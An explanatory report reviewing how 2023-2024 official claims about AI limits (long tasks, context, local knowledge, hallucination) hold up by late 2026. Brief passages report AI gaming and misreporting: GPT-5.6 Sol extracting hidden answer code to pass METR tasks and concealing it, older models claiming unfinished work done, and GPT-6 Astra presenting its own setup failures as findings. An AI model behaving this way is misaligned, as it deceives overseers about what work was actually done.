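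When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results on 8 May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks. The main reason is a shortage of long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those, relying on estimates for the rest. Locating the point where an agent fails half the time requires tasks on both sides of that point, and the strongest models now fail too few. Short tasks don't make up for the shortage. According to *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a blog post, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 98% of the 82 tasks that take people up to four minutes, which gives almost no information about its limits. The post calls for tasks of 16 hours to five days.

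Cheating also makes time horizons hard to measure. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run on the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, and excluding them gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these estimates robust.

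Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested the time-horizon method without its assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. He found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rises steadily outside that range. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. Part of the progress from GPT-4 to the models of early 2025 was less impressive than it looks in the table, and the later progress was harder to achieve.

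*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined the human completion times. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between testers would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the rate of growth changed by less than 10% in every variation tried. The growth rate could change more if METR gave harder tasks to stronger testers, but METR has not published the data needed to test this. The trend is thus better established than any single horizon. The possible error in single horizons has a limited effect on the claim about long tasks, because dividing Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours by 2.3 still leaves more than five hours.

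On 20 November 2026, METR published a new set of results that includes much longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which presents these results, also reports that abilities were getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that recent models including GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

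The update also tested work that needs judgement, with weaker results. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two such tests. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Models have made some progress at designing evaluations. METR rated newer ones, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar".

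### What agents finish in real research work

OpenAI has published figures on how its agents handle tasks its own researchers needed done. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), it estimated that in October the agents completed, without help, 46% of assigned tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success depended heavily on the kind of work, with rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code that serves models to users.

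GPT-5's curve from the worked example predicts a success rate of about 44% on three-hour tasks. OpenAI's agents of October 2026 therefore did about as well on real research tasks as GPT-5 did on METR's tidier ones 14 months earlier. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ and OpenAI's staff chose which ones to give the agents. Staff may have withheld tasks they expected an agent to fail, which would raise the success rate. They may also have assigned harder tasks as the models improved, which would hide some of the progress.

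In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that the gap between benchmarks and real work is very large. He compared the 80% horizons implied by benchmarks with internal figures from OpenAI and Google for the same models. He found that the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. In another comparison, the benchmark horizon was 26.7 hours, 133 times as long as OpenAI's figure of about 12 minutes.

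Those ratios are uncertain because METR had not measured the benchmark horizons that Naam used. He estimated them from the models' scores on a general index of AI ability, which extends METR's method into a range where METR calls it unreliable. Naam also considers the objection that some of the tasks were impossible, which would lower the internal figures. In addition, an 80% horizon is always much shorter than a 50% one. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes, and its 50% horizon was 137 minutes. Even so, an error in the conversion would have to be enormous to remove a 33-fold gap, and OpenAI's own finding that its models do worse on employees' tasks than on METR's original ones also supports the existence of a gap.

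The most likely reason is that METR's tasks come with complete instructions and an automatic check. A researcher's request often depends on project knowledge that the agent lacks, which the UK government listed as a separate limitation in 2023. The large difference between monitoring and serving code also suggests that a task's difficulty depends on more than its length.

### Loops and self-correction

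The UK government made its claim about loops on little evidence. In Annex A, it relied on users who had seen AutoGPT get stuck asking and answering its own questions. The evidence against the claim was just as weak and came from an unverified blog post reporting that AutoGPT had built an app.

METR does not count loops separately, but its failure rates set an upper limit on how often they occur. An agent that keeps repeating the same steps eventually reaches METR's limit on tokens or time and fails the task. Claude Opus 4.6 failed only 2% of its attempts at the shortest tasks for any reason, so loops cannot be frequent there. On longer tasks, where failures are common, the success rates do not show how many failures are due to loops.

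The statement that agents "cannot self-correct" is easier to judge, and it is no longer true. METR describes the typical task of several hours as debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem. An agent that could not notice and repair a fault would almost never finish such a task, but leading agents now finish many.

Self-correction is still unreliable. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, agents usually ignored evidence of their own errors. The 2024 models that AISI tested sometimes reported finishing work they had not done. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating in 2026 can similarly make a task appear complete to the person in charge when the agent has only found a way past the test. METR also noted that the model sometimes concealed its misbehaviour. An agent that hides a shortcut is harder to supervise than one stuck in a loop, because the loop is a visible failure.

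### Which remedy worked

In a discussion paper, the UK government attributed poor performance on long tasks to short context windows and a shortage of training data about long pieces of work. Of its four suggested remedies, more data on long tasks comes closest to what happened. Newsroom America reports that reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. With this method, a model in effect produces its own training data by attempting tasks. The UK government did not include the method among its remedies, but elsewhere in the paper it mentioned training models to act as autonomous agents as a promising research direction.

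Much of the gain comes from written reasoning, which the same kind of training improved. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the model's 50% horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes when written reasoning is switched off. With reasoning and tools, the same model can finish tasks about a working week long. The two figures come from different sets of tasks, so their ratio doesn't precisely measure what reasoning adds.

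Better scaffolds seem to have mattered less than better models. When METR moved to new testing software in January 2026, it ran five models on the same tasks with both the old and new software, which used different scaffolds. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 289 minutes with the old software and 270 with the new. GPT-4o had the largest relative difference, with 9.2 minutes on the old and 6.0 on the new. From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, by contrast, the horizon grew about 90-fold. But both of METR's set-ups were competent, so the comparison does not show how a 2026 model would do in something like AutoGPT.

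This account also fits what the models still do badly. Reinforcement learning works best where success is quick and easy to check. METR found models weakest at choosing a research direction and designing a useful evaluation, neither of which can be checked quickly and easily. If developers find a good way to train models on work that only people can judge, this part of the limitation could also disappear quickly.

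### Verdicts

| What is scored | First result to meet the threshold | Position in late 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short plans in ordinary wording | o1-preview, September 2024 | GPT-5 had already matched an established planning program in 2025 | Gone |
| Short plans with disguised names | None | Models solve many such problems, but the 2025 tests still found a drop | Narrowed |
| Loops and self-correction | For "cannot self-correct": agents completing tasks of several hours, by late 2025 | Loops are rare on short tasks; agents repair some errors and miss others | Narrowed |
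| Day-long tasks (more than four and up to 20 hours) | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Leading models complete well-specified software tasks of this length; real work lags behind | Narrowed |
| Longer projects that need judgement | None | Models can finish some week-long tasks with checkable results, but do poorly where people must judge the work | Persists |

OpenAI's figures provide the evidence from use needed to call the limitation "gone" for short plans, because an agent could hardly finish a two-to-four-hour research task without a workable plan. They don't justify that label for day-long tasks, since OpenAI's agents still failed more than half of the tasks that were only two to four hours long, although AISI's statement that no model could complete a day-long task is out of date.

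No one has yet scored models on writing a novel, the UK government's own example. METR's tasks include no fiction, and a good score in software engineering is weak evidence that a model can hold a plot together over 300 pages. Sales of books written with AI would not settle the question either, because buyers cannot tell how much a human editor fixed. In a fair test, readers would judge complete novels written by models and not edited by humans alongside novels by published authors, without knowing which were which.

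## Context, memory and local knowledge

In 2023, the UK government partly blamed short context windows for models' trouble with long tasks, but its two papers used "context" and "memory" for several different problems. A document may be too long for the model's window. If it fits, the model may overlook a passage in the middle, or reading the document may cost too much. The model may have no record of the document the next day. Much of what a worker needs to know about a company is not in any document. A longer window solves only the first problem, so the table lists five claims separately, all from October 2023.

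| Claim | Source | Evidence | Remedy suggested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 accepts about 24,000 words, and Claude up to about 75,000 | UK government, Annex A | Published window sizes | Longer windows, retrieval |
| Accuracy "can suffer for very long prompts", especially if the key facts are in the middle | UK government, Annex A | Published studies | Research on handling long prompts |
| Running costs "increase quadratically with prompt length" | UK government, Annex A | Published research | Research on cheaper processing |
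| Use does not update a model, and memory of earlier tasks and users "is not explicitly built in" | UK government, Annex A | How the models work | Longer windows, retrieval |
| Models lack knowledge of a particular company, project or code base and "cannot learn it from the available data" | UK government, discussion paper | None cited | Private data, more efficient fine-tuning, more computing power and others |

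### Windows of a million tokens

The context window has to hold everything a model works with, including the instructions, any documents, the conversation so far, the output of its tools and the reply it is writing. An English word averages about one and a third tokens, so GPT-4's limit of 24,000 words is about 32,000 tokens and Claude's limit of 75,000 words is about 100,000. Anyone with a longer document had to split or summarise it first.

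The UK government did not say how long a context window would need to be. A reasonable threshold is a million tokens (about 750,000 words), ten times the longest window it mentioned. Google announced a model with a window that size, Gemini 1.5 Pro, in February 2024, four months after the UK assessment. Tech Jacks Solutions, a website that cites Anthropic's technical documents, lists the same size for Claude Fable 5, a model from 2026. A single reply from that model can be up to 128,000 tokens, or about 96,000 words.

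Many novels are shorter than 96,000 words, so lack of room would no longer explain a bad novel by a 2026 model. Some material still does not fit in a context window. A code base of ten million lines, at roughly ten tokens per line, would fill a hundred windows of one million tokens each.

### Why long prompts cost more

The quadratic cost comes from attention, the operation that relates the tokens of a text to one another. In the sentence "The keys to the cabinet were missing", a model has to connect "were" with "keys" and not with the nearer word "cabinet". For each token, it does the following:

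1. It computes three lists of numbers, called the query, the key and the value.
2. It compares the token's query with the token's own key and with the key of every earlier token. Each comparison produces a score.
3. It turns the scores into weights that add up to one.
4. It averages the values using those weights and passes the result on to the next part of the network.

The second step is the expensive one for long texts. The first token needs one comparison, the second needs two, and so on, so the number of comparisons for a prompt of n tokens is:

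1 + 2 + ... + n = n(n + 1) / 2

Attention takes about 50 million comparisons between tokens for a 10,000-token text and about 5 billion for a 100,000-token text, so the work grows a hundredfold when the text is ten times as long.

Total computation grows more slowly than the computation for attention, because the rest of the network processes each token separately, so its work grows only in proportion to the length. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a prompt of 10,000 tokens takes 100 units of computation, 10 of them for attention.

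| Prompt length | Attention | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tokens | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| 100,000 tokens | 1,000 | 900 | 1,900 |
| 1 million tokens | 100,000 | 9,000 | 109,000 |

The first tenfold increase in prompt length multiplies total computation by 19, and the second multiplies it by 57. The UK government's claim was therefore right about attention but overstated how fast the total grows, except for very long prompts.

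Developers have made attention faster in several ways. Better programs for computing it make the same number of comparisons but finish much sooner, because they avoid writing the full table of scores to a chip's slower memory. Some models also make fewer comparisons. Many of their layers compare each token only with the nearest few thousand or with a small selection of earlier ones. With a limit of 4,000 comparisons per token, a prompt of 100,000 tokens needs about 400 million comparisons per layer instead of 5 billion, but those layers may miss a connection between distant passages.

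Caching helps when a user or an agent sends the same text repeatedly. The provider stores the keys and values from the first reading, so the model doesn't have to compute them again. Adding a 1,000-token question to 100,000 stored tokens takes about 100 million comparisons, a fiftieth as many as processing all the text from the start. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of the model, mentions separate prices for writing to a cache and reading from it. At the standard price of $10 per million input tokens, reading a 100,000-token report once costs $1, but an agent that sent it again at each of 200 steps without a cache would spend $200.

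Leading companies publish little about how their models compute attention, so outsiders cannot say which method has saved the most. Annex A warned that cost "may limit the application of very large prompts". Companies now sell the public access to models that accept million-token prompts, so cost no longer prevents their use, though it is still a good reason to send less text.

### How much of the window a model uses well

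The advertised window is the amount of text a model accepts. The length it uses well can be much shorter, and it depends on the task. In 2023, models answered best when the relevant passage was near the start or end of the prompt, and often missed it in between. Researchers called this pattern "lost in the middle". Tests of long prompts now ask for three different things:

- **Finding one fact.** The tester hides an odd sentence in a long text and asks about it. A model can pass by matching the words of the question to the only passage that resembles them.
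- **Tracking several facts.** In OpenAI's MRCR test, a long artificial conversation contains several nearly identical requests, such as eight for a poem about the same animal. The model has to reproduce, say, the third poem. All eight match the question, so it must also keep them apart and in order.
- **Reasoning over a whole document.** The answer depends on combining passages. For example, a footnote on page 40 may exclude a cost that appears in a table on page 6.

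The threshold for the first two is a score of at least 90% on prompts longer than any model accepted in 2023. OpenAI published these results for MRCR with eight similar requests:

| Prompt length | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 256,000 to 512,000 tokens | 91.5% | 100.0% |
| 512,000 to 1 million tokens | 73.8% | 96.3% |

GPT-5.6 Sol met the 90% standard on this task with prompts of up to about 512,000 tokens, and GPT-6 Astra met it with prompts of up to a million. These results use each model's best score at any reasoning setting, so lower settings may do worse. The similar requests occur throughout the conversation, so a model that regularly missed the middle of a prompt could not score 96%. For the same reason, a model with that score should have little trouble finding a single distinctive fact.

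Reasoning over documents is much less reliable. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported results for GDP.pdf, a test that the data company Surge AI built from 100 professional documents totaling 4,592 pages. Experts wrote 1,275 grading criteria, and an answer passes only if it meets all the criteria for its task. GPT-6 Astra passed 33.2% of the tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol 28.2% and Claude Fable 5.1 26.2%.

Length cannot be the main reason for those scores. The average document has 46 pages, or about 23,000 words at 500 words a page, which would just have fitted into GPT-4's context window in 2023. The models also have to read charts and tables, which is a separate skill from handling long text.

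The strict scoring also lowers the result. If each document has one task, a task has about 13 criteria. A model that met each criterion 92% of the time, with independent errors, would meet all 13 on only about a third of tasks. GPT-6 Astra may therefore get most of each answer right.

### Retrieval, notes and memory features

In Annex A, the UK government compared the context window to short-term memory and retrieval to long-term memory. A retrieval system splits documents into passages and usually converts each into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It converts the user's question too, finds the passages with the most similar lists and adds them to the prompt. This lets a firm with 50,000 documents use a model whose context window holds only a few hundred.

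Retrieval works badly when the answer isn't in any one passage. If a manager asks which contracts lack a termination clause, the search returns passages about termination, which come from the contracts that have the clause. To answer correctly, the system has to check every contract.

Web search lets models retrieve information about recent events. In October 2023, most models had no access to current information, and GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 91.5% on BrowseComp, which tests how well models find obscure information online.

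An agent faces a related problem when its own work fills the context window. The usual solution, called compaction, replaces the earlier text with a summary. OpenAI acknowledges that each compaction can lose details, such as why an attempted fix failed. In its coding tool Codex, GPT-6 Astra can instead keep notes from one window to the next and search the full text of earlier windows. The feature was experimental at launch, and OpenAI planned to make it the default for the model within weeks.

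Chatbots use a similar method to remember users. The product saves a fact, such as the user being a vegetarian, and adds it to later prompts. OpenAI began testing a feature like this in ChatGPT in February 2024. Some products can therefore now remember earlier tasks and users, although the underlying model works as before.

None of these methods changes the model's parameters, so the model still does not learn from practice as an employee would. A notes file helps only if someone, or the model itself, has written down the relevant information and that note reaches the prompt. Fine-tuning does change the parameters, but it takes a separate training run. One advantage of notes over training is that a user can read, correct or delete them, while removing a single fact from a model's parameters is much harder.

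### Newcomers and insiders

In its discussion paper, the UK government called models "generically competent" but short of knowledge about a task's particular setting. Most tests measure only general competence. For example, the tasks behind METR's time horizons suit someone new to the project, and METR cautions that a professional who already knew the project would probably need less time than its human completion times indicate.

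METR has also studied people who do know the project. It recruited 16 experienced open-source developers for its first trial, as Willison, a programmer, noted on his blog. From February to June 2025, they worked on real tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%.

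This result fits the claim about local knowledge, because the developers knew their projects well and the AI tools lacked that knowledge. It doesn't prove the claim, because the trial did not separate missing context from other possible causes, such as the time people spent checking the AI's code. The trial also measured people working with AI, so even a large speed-up would not have shown that an agent could do the work alone.

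METR (2026) repeated the experiment from August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. They had a median of ten years' experience and worked on more than 800 tasks. The estimates had moved in AI's favour, but all the intervals for the second trial include no effect:

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
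| Second trial, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR considers the second trial unreliable, mainly because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One said he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take him 20.

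To see how this biases the result, suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI halves the time on three and saves no time on the other seven. The average saving is 15%, but if the developer withholds those three tasks from the trial, the measured saving is zero.

METR had cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably added to the problem. Time had also become harder to measure because some developers worked on something else while an agent was running. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much more.

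*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and found a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Developers could therefore tell to some extent where AI would help, which makes the missing tasks a bigger problem.

### Tests based on paid work

Two benchmarks compare AI with professionals in many occupations. *GDPval* (Patwardhan and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI, contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, which take an expert seven hours on average. Other experts compare the model's work with a professional's, and the score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the original study, scored 47.6%.

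Scores rose quickly. Aigazine, a news site, reports that GPT-5 scored 38.8%. By December 2025, GPT-5.2 had reached 70.9%, a figure *GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025) also reports, and the more expensive GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74.1%.

For the Remote Labor Index, researchers collected 240 projects from freelancers on Upwork, including architectural plans, animations and web applications. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Three evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the professional's, and the majority decides.

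The best agent managed this on 2.5% of projects when the index was launched in 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives later results of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8%, reached by July 2026, for Claude Fable 5. Better models don't account for all of the rise, because the newer agents also had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised each draft. Claude Fable 5 costs more per token, so it had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other two.

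GPT-5.2 scored 70.9% on GDPval but only 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index. Missing local knowledge is unlikely to explain the gap, because both benchmarks supply the instructions and files each task needs. When Scale Labs examined failed projects from earlier agents, 45.6% were amateurish and 35.7% were incomplete. Others were inconsistent, such as a house whose design changed from one view to the next. These are mostly failures of craft, and many of the projects required video or 3D modelling.

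Neither benchmark is a good test of the UK government's claim about local knowledge. The Decoder notes that models get only one attempt at each GDPval assignment. The Remote Labor Index leaves out projects that require talking to the client, which is how a freelancer usually finds out what the brief omits. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on such tests to correlate with real usefulness, but consider the tasks too self-contained to show that AI could take over a whole job.

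### A test on one organisation's own work

The research organisation Epoch AI has tried a more direct test, using tasks that its own staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research. The test covered 11 tasks and six models (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The models had to gather context and use tools, and Epoch judged them by the standards it applies to employees.

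*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the criteria on average, but Epoch would have rejected or sent back their work on every task. They were better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at picking up patterns from examples. For one task, Claude Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's graphics but still produced a cluttered chart, while an Epoch designer made a clean, simple one.

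The cluttered chart is relevant to the claim that models "cannot learn" local knowledge from the available data, because the model had the house style in its examples but did not apply it. A larger context window or better retrieval would not have helped.

In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as a finding about the models it was testing. This mistake had little to do with local knowledge, because any careful researcher should have noticed it, even without experience at Epoch.

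Eleven tasks at one small organisation are limited evidence, but the result has held for newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found in November that none of six models met Epoch's employee standard. Models have improved at simpler work. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

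Access to private data is the easiest of the discussion paper's remedies for companies to apply, because they can let an agent read their files and code. They can also let the model ask questions, which could bring out knowledge that nobody has written down, provided the model detects that something is missing. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as better than earlier models at asking questions when the answer could change the outcome, and in Codex it can continue with other parts of the job while it waits for a reply.

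### Verdicts

| What is scored | First result to meet the threshold | Position in late 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short context windows | Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 | Leading public models accept about a million tokens | Gone |
| Poor use of long prompts | For finding and tracking facts: GPT-5.6 Sol, by September 2026 at the latest | GPT-6 Astra tracks facts across a million tokens but fails most demanding document tasks | Narrowed |
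| Quadratic running costs | Public sale of million-token prompts, 2024 | Full attention still grows quadratically, but shortcuts and caching make long prompts affordable for many uses | Narrowed |
| No updating through use | None | Leading public models keep the same parameters during a conversation | Persists |
| No memory of earlier tasks and users | ChatGPT's memory feature, 2024 | Products store notes and search old conversations, but can lose details | Narrowed |
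| No knowledge of a particular workplace | For "cannot learn it": OpenAI's agents on in-house research tasks, by March 2026 | Agents can use what they find in files; none met Epoch's employee standard | Narrowed |

The last verdict depends on the word "cannot". OpenAI's agents probably could not have completed as many in-house research tasks as they did without learning something about the company's code and projects. Much of the knowledge relevant to that work was already in files. A model used in a sales team or a ministry has less to read, because more of what the staff know comes from unrecorded meetings and past disputes.

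## False statements and invented sources

Official assessments from 2023 and 2024 found that language models too often made something up when they lacked information, instead of acknowledging the gap or requesting what was missing. The table separates the assessments' statements into five claims.

| Claim | Source | Evidence | Remedy suggested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems "regularly produce plausible yet incorrect answers" with high confidence | UK government, discussion paper, October 2023 | Published research | Knowledge repositories, better fine-tuning, teaching models what they do and do not know |
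| It is "unclear whether this is fully resolvable with current model architectures" | UK government, Annex A, October 2023 | How the models work | Up-to-date knowledge repositories |
| Models "commonly generate non-existent citations, biographies, or facts" | Interim *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety*, May 2024 | Published studies | None given with the claim |
| AI is not capable of "reliably avoiding false statements" | The same report | Agreement among most experts | None given with the claim |
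| Generative AI can present false content with confidence ("confabulation") | NIST, generative AI profile, July 2024 | How the models work | Checking sources and citations, among others |

NIST, the US standards agency, chose the term "confabulation" over the more common "hallucination". Besides false statements, its term covers text that departs from the prompt or contradicts what the model wrote earlier. A summary that misreports a document is therefore a confabulation even if what the summary says happens to be true.

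By the report's usual thresholds, a limitation described with "regularly" or "commonly" no longer holds if fewer than one answer in ten is false. One described with "reliably" no longer holds if the system gives no more false answers than a competent person would.

### Four ways to count mistakes

Most tests of factual accuracy use short questions with one correct answer, because a long reply can contain dozens of claims and is hard to grade. The best known is SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024. According to *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), it has 4,326 questions, and both GPT-4o and Claude answered fewer than half correctly at the time. As OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* explains, a grader marks each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Researchers turn those marks into several measures:

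- **Accuracy** is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly.
- **Error rate** is the share of all questions that it answers wrongly.
- **Abstention rate** is the share that it declines to answer.
- **Hallucination rate**, as Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, define it, is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions not answered correctly. It shows how often a model that doesn't have the right answer gives a wrong one instead of declining or giving a partial answer.

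The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. Suppose two models are each asked 100 questions. Model A gets 70 right and 25 wrong and declines 5. Model B gets 40 right and 12 wrong and declines 48. Model A ranks first if the measure is how many answers are right, but second if it is how few are wrong.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 40% | A |
| Error rate | 25% | 12% | B |
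| Hallucination rate | 25 / 30 = 83% | 12 / 60 = 20% | B |
| Score if a wrong answer costs 1 point | 70 − 25 = 45 | 40 − 12 = 28 | A |
| Score if a wrong answer costs 3 points | 70 − 75 = −5 | 40 − 36 = 4 | B |

Model A would be more useful to somebody preparing for a pub quiz, and Model B to a pharmacist.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and only 20.8% incorrectly, because it declined to answer most of the questions. Ranking the models by accuracy therefore puts o4-mini first, although it is older and much less trustworthy.

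A low hallucination rate can also mislead, because a model can achieve one by declining to answer nearly every question. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, listed the tiny MiniCPM5-1B with the lowest hallucination rate, 1%, on one version of its leaderboard. When Jackson and colleagues launched their benchmark, a program that always replied "I don't know" would have ranked fourth out of 36 models on their main score.

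### Why models guess

In Annex A, the UK government briefly explained that training a model to produce likely text does not teach it to check facts. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a 2025 preprint by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, gives a more detailed account, which the researchers developed further in a 2026 article in *Nature*. The account has two parts, one about pre-training and one about scoring.

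Kalai and colleagues show that a model will produce false statements even if every sentence in its training text is true. They use birthdays as an example. If a fifth of the birthdays mentioned in the training text appear exactly once, perhaps in an obituary, a statistical rule that goes back to Alan Turing implies that about a fifth of the birthdays people might ask about will not have appeared at all. No pattern connects a name to a date, so the model cannot work out the missing ones. If it answers in the usual style of its training text, it will give a date, which will almost always be wrong. They conclude that such a model should give false answers about at least 20% of birthdays. It will rarely be wrong about capital cities, because they appear many times in the text.

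Their general result compares producing a true statement with recognising one. It uses the model's own probabilities to sort statements into true and false, and then proves that:

error rate ≥ 2 × (share of statements sorted wrongly) − |V| / |E| − δ

|V| is the number of valid responses and |E| the number of plausible false ones, so for birthdays the ratio is small. δ measures how far the model's probabilities are from matching the training text, and pre-training tends to make it small. If a model sorts true and false birthdays no better than a coin toss, the share sorted wrongly is one half and the error rate is close to 100%.

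The proof does not depend on the network's design or on predicting one word at a time. This weakens Annex A's suggestion that the architecture may be the obstacle, because another architecture trained to imitate the same text would have the same problem with one-off facts.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that invented references don't fit the birthday explanation well, since authors publicise their work and a book or article usually appears in many places. They suggest that neural networks are worse than a database at storing exact titles.

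After pre-training, developers try to reduce false statements, but they also compare models using benchmarks that give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing is always the better strategy on such a test, because even a random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while declining to answer has none. Of ten widely used benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, gave some, but under its instructions, an honest "I don't know" could still rank below an answer judged fair despite containing invented facts.

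They propose charging for mistakes and stating the price in the question. Let p be the model's confidence, meaning the probability that its answer is right, and let t be the confidence that the tester wants it to have before it answers. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t / (1 − t). The expected score from answering is:

p × 1 − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

Answering pays if this is more than zero. Multiplying by 1 − t, which is positive, gives:

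p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t > 0

p − pt − t + pt > 0

p > t

Answering raises a model's expected score only when its confidence exceeds t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The preprint mistakenly gives this penalty as 2, and the *Nature* article corrects it.) A model that is 60% sure should decline, because its expected score for answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6. At 80% it should answer, because its expected score is 0.2. In ordinary scoring, t = 0.

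Kalai and colleagues tested how a simple safeguard affects models' results under the two kinds of scoring. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice and declined if it judged that its two answers disagreed. The results below, from February 2026, use ordinary questions that state no penalty. The error rates are derived from the published scores.

| Model | Right, without and with the check | Wrong, without and with the check |
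|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% and 61% | 28% and 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% and 42% | 44% and 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% and 36% | 47% and 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% and 34% | 30% and 20% |

The check removed about two-thirds of the errors for three of the models and a third for Claude Opus 4.5. It also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who wanted to lead an accuracy ranking would leave it out. When the questions stated the scoring rule, models with the check did better at every penalty, including zero. The zero-penalty result is less impressive because the researchers replaced the check in that case with one that picked the better of the two answers.

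### How much the scoring explains

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) accepts that current benchmarks reward guessing, but argues that this only worsens a problem that would exist anyway, because imperfect data and basic limits on computation guarantee some false answers. It also points to a second incentive, which changing the benchmarks would not remove. Many developers train models on human ratings, and raters often prefer a fluent, confident answer to a hedged one.

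A proof by Xu and colleagues (2024), which *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) presents alongside the incentive account, is a stronger objection. Xu and colleagues define hallucination as any disagreement between a model and a function that gives the correct output, and prove that every language model hallucinates on some input. OpenAI's research summary for general readers, *Why language models hallucinate*, maintains that hallucinations are avoidable because a model can decline to answer.

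These positions conflict less than they seem to, because Xu and colleagues also count "I don't know" as a failure whenever a correct answer exists. Their proof therefore rules out a model that answers every question correctly, but not one that says "I don't know" when unsure. The proof also doesn't establish how often failures occur, so a model that was wrong once in a billion questions would be consistent with it.

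The experiments also raise a difficulty for the incentive account. When Kalai and colleagues told the four models that they would lose 3 or 9 points for a wrong answer, all four scored below zero without the check, which is worse than if they had declined every question. Stating the penalty was therefore not enough to stop them from guessing. This does not refute the account, since developers had trained these models under the old incentives, but it suggests that models also need to learn to judge their own confidence, which new instructions at test time cannot teach them.

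The proposal also has practical limits, some of which Kalai and colleagues list. Users almost never state how sure they want a model to be. Sorting answers into right, wrong and declined leaves no category for a useful answer such as "probably, but check". No single penalty suits every question, because a false weight limit for a lift does more harm than a false expansion of an acronym.

### Short questions without web search

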